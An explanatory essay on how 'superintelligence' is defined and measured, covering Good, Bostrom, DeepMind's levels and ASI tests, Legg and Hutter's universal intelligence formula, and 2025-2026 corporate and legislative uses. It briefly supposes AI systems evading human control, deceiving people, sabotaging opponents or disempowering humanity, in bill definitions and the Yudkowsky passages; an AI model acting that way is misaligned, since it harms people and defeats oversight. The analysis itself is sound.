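# Superintelligence: what the concept means and how the path from human to posthuman to superintelligence is argued for

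## What does "superintelligence" mean, and where does the idea come from?

A superintelligence is any mind that greatly surpasses humans in all or nearly all cognitive domains, including scientific reasoning and social intelligence. Most people who use the word mean a superintelligent AI, usually called artificial superintelligence (ASI). Philosophers also discuss the possibility of a human becoming superintelligent in stages, through genetic changes, brain implants or a transfer of the mind to a computer.

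The idea goes back to a 1965 article about machines that design better machines, and its standard definition dates from the late 1990s. Since 2025 the word has also become a product slogan and the US federal government's official name for all AI. These uses conflict, so readers who see the word in a headline often have to work out which one the writer intends.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

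Writers on AI usually place superintelligence third in a series that begins with narrow AI, which does one kind of task. A standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess.

The next level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, the philosophers Turner and Schneider (2020) describe it as intelligence that combines insights from different subjects and shows flexibility and common sense. In their view, it must function at least as well as people do, in all tasks or a key range of them, but it need not work the way the brain does. An AI that could do any desk job in a company, given the same briefing as a new employee, would be a clear case.

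ASI is the step after AGI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, draws the usual contrast between AGI, which matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence, which goes far beyond it. Any example has to be imaginary, such as a single system that outdoes the best physicists at physics, the best diplomats at negotiation, and the best people in nearly every other field.

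Today's chatbots and AI agents fit this series badly. In Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*, an explainer from September 2026, Amanda Caswell classes large language models (the technology behind chatbots) as narrow AI. That is hard to defend, because she also notes that the latest systems write software, analyse images and operate computers, and Deep Blue had no such range. The fit is bad partly because the series mixes up how many tasks a system can do with how well it does them. A system can attempt many kinds of task and still do some of them worse than a person, or it can be far better than any person at a few tasks and useless at the rest. There is also no agreed test for AGI, so people can disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

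### From Good's machine to Bostrom's intellect

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, gave the first influential definition in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.

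Good used this definition to argue that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and the process would repeat. This "intelligence explosion", as Good called it, would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers called a similar idea the "technological singularity", which Turner and Schneider explain as a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses human intelligence, with unpredictable consequences for civilisation.

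A machine that was better than every human engineer at designing machines could start the intelligence explosion even if it were hopeless at writing poems or comforting a friend. So a system might set off the change Good had in mind some time before it met his definition.

Most people now use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. In a paper arguing that superhuman AI would probably arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He named social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among these fields. Unlike Good's definition, this one includes intellects that are not machines. It also requires superiority in "practically every" field rather than "all", so a mind can qualify even if it lacks an odd skill. Naming the fields makes clear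 that a superb calculator would not qualify, nor would a scientific genius who doesn't understand people.

A large company, or science as a whole, does things that no individual could do, so Bostrom had to decide whether such bodies are already superintelligences. In the revised text of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argues that they are not, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single human brain in many fields. For instance, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". In a follow-up paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that companies and scientific communities are not integrated enough to count as one intellect. This second reason seems stronger, because a company could appoint a quick-witted spokesperson to hold the conversation and still be a group of people with separate minds.

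The same follow-up paper changes "much smarter than" to "vastly outperforms", which shifts the emphasis from a quality of the mind to the results it gets. It also applies the definition to Deep Blue, which doesn't qualify because it was good only at chess and, even at chess, was not vastly better than the best humans. No human player can now match the best chess programs, but they still don't qualify because the definition requires breadth.

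Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide public, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" the cognitive performance of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The earlier definition compared it with the best human brains and included a list of fields. Read literally, the new wording lowers the bar, since exceeding people in general is easier than exceeding the most gifted of them. Bostrom probably didn't intend this, but the definition no longer makes clear whether the comparison is with an average person, a genius or humanity as a whole. Estimates of how near superintelligence is can depend on which is meant.

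Turner and Schneider give the shortest definition, writing that superintelligent AI "surpasses us in all domains: scientific reasoning, social intelligence, and more". Their list has scientific reasoning instead of scientific creativity and social intelligence instead of social skills, and it omits wisdom. They also leave out "greatly", which loosens the definition, since a system slightly better than people at everything would qualify. But they return to "all" from "virtually all", which excludes a system that is enormously better at everything except, say, telling jokes. They cite Bostrom's book for the definition, so they probably meant to summarize it rather than propose a rival. Even so, the differences are a reason not to rely heavily on any one phrasing.

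### What the definition leaves open

Bostrom's definitions all describe what a superintelligence can do and leave open what it is made of. He listed a digital computer, a network of computers, "cultured cortical tissue" (brain cells grown in a laboratory) and anything else that might work. The definitions don't require silicon, though nearly everyone now trying to build a superintelligence uses it.

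Bostrom's 1998 text also leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, so a system with no experiences of its own could qualify if it performed well enough. This lets ASI researchers ask whether a machine outthinks people without first settling whether it feels anything. The question is harder to set aside for a person who hopes to become superintelligent, because that person presumably wants to experience the result. Turner and Schneider accordingly count "the consciousness problem" among the complications of replacing brain tissue with chips.

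The definition also doesn't specify a superintelligence's goals. Bostrom argues in the follow-up paper that it could have almost any goal, and gives the example of one that wants only to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. This is in some tension with the inclusion of "general wisdom" among the named fields, since people would not ordinarily call someone who cared only about paperclips wise. The definition is consistent if wisdom means good judgement about how to reach a goal, whatever the goal is.

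The definitions also differ on whether a superintelligence could have begun as a person. Good's ultraintelligent machine was a machine from the start, while Bostrom's "intellect" could have started as a human mind. Turner and Schneider define only superintelligent AI, but later in the same chapter they imagine a customer "longing for superintelligence" who considers buying Merge, a fictional series of brain enhancements that would gradually augment all of the customer's mental functions and move them to the cloud over five years. They evidently apply the word to the result of that process too.

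Discussion of the human route also relies on the terms "enhancement" and "therapy". An enhancement raises a person's abilities, while a therapy restores them. Turner and Schneider mention an artificial hippocampus, under development at the University of Southern California, that could let people with severe memory impairment form new memories. For them it would be a therapy, but a similar device that gave a healthy student an exceptional memory would be an enhancement. Turner and Schneider acknowledge that some writers reject the distinction because many cases are hard to classify.

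A posthuman is a being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it is no longer unambiguously human. Posthumans need not be superintelligent. Someone of ordinary intelligence who lived for a thousand years in perfect health might well count as posthuman. Transhumanists, who want people to be free to extend their capacities with technology, see enhancement as the way to become posthuman, and some think further enhancement could lead to superintelligence.

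### How companies and governments use the word

In a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta meant to bring a personal one to everybody, which would help people reach their goals, create things and be better friends. He did not define the term. His later essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, refers to "superintelligence beyond human capacity", which is closer to the technical sense but does not specify how far beyond, or at which tasks.

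By October 2026, according to Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026), Meta was presenting Muse, a personal AI agent it had launched in the United States and Canada in early September, as the means of delivering personal superintelligence. More than 10 million people had activated it, and a quarter of them used it daily. "Personal" here describes whom the system serves, and an assistant can be personal without being smarter than people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, uses "superintelligence" for something far more capable than an assistant in a pair of smart glasses. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes his warning that it is hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

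Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" differs from the technical sense in another way. Suleyman describes systems that always serve people, work within limits and "tend towards the domain specific", and contrasts them with a design meant to beat all humans at all tasks. The leading example is medical. Suleyman reports that a Microsoft system scored 85% on the diagnostic puzzles printed in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors managed about 20% at best. Such a system may be superhuman at diagnosis, but by the reasoning Bostrom applied to Deep Blue it is not a superintelligence. Bostrom did allow for domain-specific "superintelligences", in quotation marks, but set them aside as a separate topic. Suleyman's term also requires good conduct, while the technical one concerns only ability.

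Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligence, as Roll Call reported on 23 September in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to reach that level. A system that only matches people is usually called AGI, so the ban would apply a full step earlier than its title suggests. The bill also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities. A low bar makes sense for legislators who want to stop a danger before it arrives, but it means that the bill and Bostrom's book use "superintelligence" for different things.

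The White House uses the term most broadly. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same scope that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, including a program that suggests films. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order did not change the reach of existing law. However, the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects what frontier systems can do.

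Trump has since pressed for the term outside government too. In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make it mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Usage is mixed. Giella found federal web pages that use both terms, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Before Trump signed the order, Caswell had pointed out that a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" might be about ChatGPT or about a future system more intelligent than any human, and that readers could not tell which from the term alone. Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to keep reserving the word for a frontier model that has reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar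 of super intelligence".

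## Which humans must it outthink, at what, and by how much?

Most definitions leave out details that determine how high Lieu's "high bar" is. To use the standard definition as a test (the outthinking criterion), someone has to decide which humans to compare a mind with, which tasks count, how big its lead must be, how long each side gets and what tools the humans may use. The same system can pass or fail depending on these choices.

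### Opponents, tasks, time and tools

A system's comparison class is the group of humans it must surpass. This could be the median person, the best individual at each task, a large organisation or all of humanity, and writers often switch between them. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe ASI as AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in all domains, or perhaps even the combined intelligence of humanity. These are very different standards, since a large manufacturer can design a modern airliner in several years, but even the best aircraft engineer could not do it alone.

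The range of tasks is hard to pin down because nobody can list every cognitive task. In the Google DeepMind framework *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) therefore call for a test to which people keep adding new tasks. They hesitate to set a pass mark, but expect it to be very high and still below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, instead starts with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match, which gives testers a finite list. For superintelligence, a list drawn from human cognition would miss abilities that people lack. Morris and colleagues think a superintelligence might have some of these, such as the ability to communicate with animals.

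*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard for judging machines. It argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities, shaped by the pressures people happened to face, so there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to have the same mix. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new skills instead. This seems sensible as advice to engineers, but much of the worry about superintelligence is about how a machine compares with the people who have to supervise it, and the proposed measure can't address that because it leaves those people out.

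Whether an AI outperforms a human also depends on the time and tools the human has. An AI that drafts a contract in a minute will beat any lawyer who also has a minute, but it may lose to one who has a week and a law library.

### The Google DeepMind test

A second group at Google DeepMind, which includes Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, makes all of these choices in one definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The paper equates this with the "Competent" level in the framework by Morris and colleagues, but the two don't quite match, because Morris and colleagues compare a system with the median adult who has the relevant skill. The median adult violinist, for example, plays the violin much better than the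 median adult.

Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. This excludes AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go. An ASI must also outperform large collectives of human experts. They chose this standard partly for convenience, because one ASI might consist of millions of copies running in parallel, and comparing it with collectives means they don't have to define where an individual ends and a group begins.

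A "collective" here means a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population, judged by the best it could achieve through either its best individual or a team of the ideal size. The humans can therefore use a single poet to write a sonnet and a whole industry to build a jet engine. If they couldn't choose the team size, an ASI could write the better sonnet merely because the human one had to be written by a committee of 20,000.

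They say an ASI should, at a minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, education and textbooks of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

Suppose the group has 20,000 experts, who put in 200,000 person-years of work over ten years. The ASI has one year to beat the result. Even 200,000 experts working for that year could not match it, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. The tenfold speed can also apply only to the thinking, since a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years whoever designs it.

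"Tens of thousands" is also imprecise. Over ten years, a group of 10,000 would supply 100,000 person-years and a group of 50,000 would supply 500,000, so a system could beat the smaller group and lose to the larger one. Nobody is going to assemble either group, so judges would have to estimate what it would have achieved. They would have some evidence if a whole field had already tried and failed for decades to solve the same problem.

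The test needs a fixed date, even if 2010 looks arbitrary, because people become more capable as their tools improve, which makes a comparison with "humans" harder to win every year. At the extreme, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task, so nothing would ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues judge that the humans in their test, with 2010 technology and ten years, could not build an ASI.

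A drawback of the fixed date is that a system might beat the 2010 experts and still lose to its real competitor, a present-day company whose staff use AI for everything. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a test may use tools, including AI tools, and suspect that the answer depends on the task. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern driver assistance, since that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, a 2010 baseline is suited to measuring how far a machine exceeds what people can do without advanced AI, and a current one to judging whether anyone could still compete with it.

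Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which doesn't depend on a date. Under this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They reject it for two reasons. One is that it is probably stricter, perhaps much stricter, because people with good AI tools might still add something useful long after the AI had surpassed every unaided expert. For example, an AI that designed drugs better than any company would fail the test if chemists could still improve its designs by a few percent.

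They also worry that the name would mislead, because people would be far from obsolete. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, an ASI would still need them to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile. This reason is weaker, since a different name would solve the problem, but the first seems sufficient, at least for anyone who wants the word to cover the earliest systems that greatly surpass people.

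### How big a lead?

Morris and colleagues rate systems for both performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than 100% of humans

A system that reaches the top level in a single task, as AlphaFold does, is a superhuman narrow AI, while one that reaches it across a wide range of non-physical tasks is an ASI.

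The last step, from the 99th percentile to the top level, can be long. If 100 million adults have a skill, a system at the 99th percentile may still have a million people ahead of it. But the top level sets no minimum margin, so a system that was only slightly better than the best human at every task would count as an ASI, though Bostrom's "vastly outperforms" would exclude it. The comparison is also with individuals, so the system need not beat a team.

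Statistics might seem to supply the missing margin. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sorts tasks into families and compares an AI with ensembles of human experts in each family. The score for a family is

m = (AI's average quality − experts' average quality) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the gap between the AI and the experts from task to task. The AI wins the family if m reaches a threshold such as 2, which corresponds to about 95% confidence. A superintelligence has to win every family, and it must meet further conditions, including sustained acceleration in its self-improvement.

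But a tiny lead can still produce a high m, because m measures how sure testers can be that there is a lead. Suppose the AI is half a point ahead on a 100-point scale and s is 10 points. With 100 tasks, m is 0.5 and the AI fails. With 10,000 tasks, the same lead gives an m of 5 and the AI passes easily, although the AI is no better than before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, uses a rougher scale that leaves the margin to judgement. In any one domain, a machine can be subhuman (worse than most people), par-human (about as good as most people) or weakly superhuman (usually better than everyone, and always better than most). The two higher levels are strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a significant margin) and optimal (nothing could do better). On this scale, a superintelligence is either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

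The "optimal" rung covers cases such as tic-tac-toe, where two players who know the game always draw, so no mind can beat a careful ten-year-old. Without this rung, a definition that strictly required outperforming humans in "all domains" would exclude every possible superintelligence. Requiring it in "virtually all" domains also solves the problem, but less precisely, because it excuses failures at tasks where there was plenty of room to do better. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence strongly motivated to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent, because in the real world it could do more than make moves on the board.

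*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition with a similar allowance for draws. A superhuman AGI must outperform a human player in at least one game, never do worse in any game, and never use a strategy that experts would judge below average. "Game" is used in the broad game-theoretic sense, which includes bargaining as well as chess. The definition handles tic-tac-toe correctly, but it is very permissive, because an AI that surpassed people only at chess and equalled them at everything else would pass.

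Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that ASI built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. They mean a machine substantially smarter than people at cognitive tasks in general. "Substantially" is probably precise enough for their argument, which concerns a machine whose lead nobody would dispute. An official deciding whether a particular model was legal would need a more precise definition.

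### What campaigners and legislators would ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known call for a ban, defines superintelligence in its preamble as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released the statement in October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably.

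"All humans" is ambiguous. It could mean each human taken separately, as in Morris and colleagues' top level, or all of them working together, who would be even harder to outthink than DeepMind's group of experts. A petition can leave this unsettled, and the vagueness may even have helped. The Future of Life Institute lists both Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, among the signatories. They could both oppose building superintelligence for now without agreeing on where it begins.

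In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics. The AI must enable a device or program to work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and create the potential for the device or program to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control. A system must have all three characteristics or be easy to modify so that it does. The first and third have no counterpart in the academic definitions, which concern how well a system thinks and leave open whether it acts by itself. An AI that only answered questions, however well, would fall outside the bill's definition unless a developer could easily turn it into an agent.

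The Sanders and Casar bill has circulated in two wordings. The sponsors' summary uses the "match or exceed" definition. The version in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", which excludes systems that only equal people. Neither version specifies which humans to compare against, so a court would have to decide whether "human cognitive performance" means that of a typical adult or that of the best specialist in each field.

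The choice of definition would decide whether a developer has to wait for approval or can never get it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently, but would only pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Under Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, people who broke or evaded its bans and pauses could face up to 20 years in prison, companies could face a "corporate death penalty", and a new agency would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

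### Three imagined systems

Three imaginary systems show how much the definitions differ. The mathematics system proves theorems better than all the world's mathematicians together and is useless at everything else. The expert-level system equals a good specialist in every field, from tax law to counselling, but never exceeds the best. The champion system clearly beats the best individual in every field, though a large, well-run organisation still does better on big projects. In this example, none of them could overthrow a government, an ability that alone would bring a system under the Sanders and Casar bill.

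| Definition | Mathematics system | Expert-level system | Champion system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 1997 definition | No | No | Yes, if its lead is large |
| Morris and colleagues | No (superhuman narrow AI) | No (expert or exceptional AGI) | Yes |
| Yudkowsky's scale | No | No | Yes against individuals, doubtful against groups |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No (between AGI and ASI) | No |
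| Future of Life Institute | No | No | Depends on "all humans" |
| U.S. Senate bill of 2025 | No | Yes, if autonomous and potentially self-modifying | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Sanders and Casar, "match or exceed" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Common Dreams' wording, "exceeds" | No | Depends on which humans | Yes |

All the definitions exclude the mathematics system, because they all require breadth. That may be right as a matter of language, but a ban on superintelligence alone could leave a very powerful narrow system untouched. According to Roll Call, the Sanders and Casar bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. A narrow system could have any of these, so the bill would partly close the gap.

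The definitions disagree most about the expert-level system. Under the "match or exceed" wording, it is an illegal superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building either AGI or superintelligence, would class it as "full" AGI, and reserves "superintelligence" for feats beyond any human or collection of humans. Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but say it falls short of their own definition. The disagreement is understandable, because the system doesn't surpass the best tax lawyer or the best counsellor at their own work, but no person has ever equalled specialists in every field.

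Copying makes the case harder. If a company ran 20,000 copies of the expert-level system at ten times human speed for a year, it would get 200,000 person-years of expert work, as much as the DeepMind group supplies in ten years. Well-coordinated copies with modern tools might beat the 2010 experts, and Genewein and colleagues allow one ASI to consist of many instances. So one copy could fail their test while all the copies together passed it, and the company could cross the line by renting more computers. A law that bans a "system" would need to specify whether the word means the trained model or everything that runs on it.

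The champion system shows the danger of a high bar. A ban that used the DeepMind definition would allow it, even though no individual could outthink it at anything, and a fleet of copies might soon overtake the large organisation as well. Genewein and colleagues wrote their definition to discuss how AI might develop after AGI, so a bar far above AGI suits their purpose. A legislature that wants to prevent superintelligence has reason to set the bar lower, but a bar at "match or exceed" might also forbid an expert-level system that could help cure diseases and that its owners could control. How to weigh those risks is a policy question that can't be settled by defining superintelligence.

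A ban also has to work before the banned thing exists, and a developer can't compare a model with human experts until after training it. The U.S. Senate bill avoids this problem by attaching no duties to its definition of superintelligence. Instead, developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme if they trained a system with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and any that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers can calculate the number of operations in advance, but it is only a rough guide to ability, and a fixed threshold goes out of date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, an equally capable version of a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years, well under the threshold. The bill lets the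 Secretary of Energy propose a new threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution that became law.

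## Can intelligence above the human level be measured on one scale?

Tests that compare a system with people measure its ability more directly than a count of computing operations does, but the comparison only goes up to the best human. On the scale that Morris and colleagues use, two systems that beat every person at everything get the same rating, even if one is far more capable than the other. Ranking minds above that level requires a scale that isn't based on comparison with people.

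### Legg and Hutter's formula

The best-known scale of this kind comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The paper turns an ordinary description of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An "agent" is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. An "environment" is whatever responds to those actions, giving the agent an observation and a reward at each turn.

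In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, but if they kept landing tails, an intelligent player would notice and start guessing zero.

An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

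Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- μ is one of those environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".

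The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of program. The environments need weights because there are infinitely many of them and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best bet. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligent person doesn't choose that answer.

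This is the strongest case for a single scale. Nothing in the formula refers to people, and an agent's score doesn't depend on who else has taken the test. The scale runs from agents that act at random to the best possible mind. It also ranks easy cases sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns almost no reward outside chess, and a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward scores higher.

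A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each a starting probability based on that environment's weight. After each observation, it updates these probabilities. It then considers every course its future could take and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Even if K were known, the search through possible futures would be impractically long. AIXI's score is therefore an upper bound that real systems can only approach. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat it as the end of a continuum that runs from AGI through ASI to "Universal AI".

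They add that AIXI is a method of learning, so a fair comparison with a trained language model would require giving AIXI the same training data. The language model might do better on a narrow set of benchmarks, but as the set of tasks grows towards all computable tasks, AIXI is guaranteed to outperform it eventually.

It is less clear where people belong on this scale. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning programs. If not, a machine could score above the human level and still be unable to follow a conversation.

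### What happens when the weights change

The weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a trading game, and their shortest programs are 2 and 3 bits long (real programs would be much longer). The maze then has a weight of 1/4 and the trading game 1/8. On another reference machine, the lengths could be swapped, which would swap the weights too.

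| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the trading game | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/8 | Score with weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Agent A is slightly more intelligent on the first machine, and agent B is much more intelligent on the second, though neither agent has changed. The swap altered each program's length by only one bit. Program lengths can differ by more between real reference machines, up to a fixed limit, which is the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other.

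Someone could even design a reference machine on which the single digit 0 means "chess". Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, at least as much as all other tasks combined, and Deep Blue could outscore an agent that was excellent at everything except chess.

Legg and Hutter reply that people should use only simple reference machines. This rules out the chess machine, which needs the rules of chess built in. They expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, because such agents do well in many environments. They concede that nobody had found an elegant way to identify one machine as the simplest.

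The reply works when one agent is good at everything. An agent that earned 0.95 in both the maze and the trading game would beat A and B with either set of weights. The reply doesn't help much with agents like A and B, which have different strengths, and current AI systems look more like them.

Another problem is that simple environments dominate the total. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's counts for about 10³⁰ times less. A realistic simulation of a drug trial or a peace negotiation would need far more than 100 extra bits, so a superintelligence's advantage in these tasks would hardly affect its score.

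*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for Legg and Hutter's definition. Legg and Hutter appeal to the razor because they think a test should, on average, reward agents for applying it correctly. That seems right, but an agent can have good reason to favor simple explanations even if its judges have no reason to care mostly about simple tasks.

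Genewein and colleagues say they use the score only to give the idea of ever broader ability a formal grounding, and don't take it literally. They allow for narrowing the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". A strict cut-off would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, so they also suggest giving these tasks more weight instead. Both options require someone to decide what is of human interest, which brings back the human judgement that the formula was supposed to avoid.

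### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they reject the "linear model", their term for the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent.

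Their main argument is about how to weight different tasks. Suppose that researchers sort all cognitive tasks into types, weight each type by importance, test a system on all of them and combine the results. "Model X" might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. For example, recognising objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but there is no obvious way to weight it against solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what most brains do.

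IQ tests give people a single score, and this may work to some extent because people who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at others. This needn't be true of machines. Language models can beat the average person on an IQ test without having the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single domain. They therefore warn against judging a system's general intelligence by one brilliant result or one absurd mistake. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be very capable, just as people are intelligent despite falling for optical illusions.

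All this is a good argument that no scale is uniquely correct, but a partly arbitrary scale can still be useful. Some close decathlons would have had a different winner under a different points table, but any sensible table would rank an Olympic decathlete above a casual jogger. Similarly, reasonable measures of intelligence can rank two language models in different orders and still place both above a pocket calculator.

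A single number leaves out less the more closely a system's abilities rise and fall together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think abilities are only weakly linked, both between species and within them. Researchers can test how closely they are linked in AI models. Genewein and colleagues recommend "benchmark stitching", which combines results from different models and benchmarks to forecast capabilities. This method would be of little use if progress on one benchmark didn't help predict progress on the others.

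Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AIs that are superhuman in some areas and far below humans in others. Schneider counts today's chatbots among them. They are too versatile to be narrow AI, and they already surpass people in several ways, but they have also struggled with tasks as basic as counting. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the idea of the "savant", which has encouraged a stereotype of them.)

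On what Schneider calls the standard view, an AGI must behave indistinguishably from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A savant system might never go through such a stage, because developers would have to fix its weaknesses and also "dumb down" its strengths, which nobody has a reason to do. People who expect a humanlike AI to appear before superintelligence and serve as a warning could therefore be caught off guard.

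A system could skip this stage even if intelligence does lie on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare gaining intelligence to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark but can take different paths. A system could match a person's overall score with very different abilities. They also deny that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

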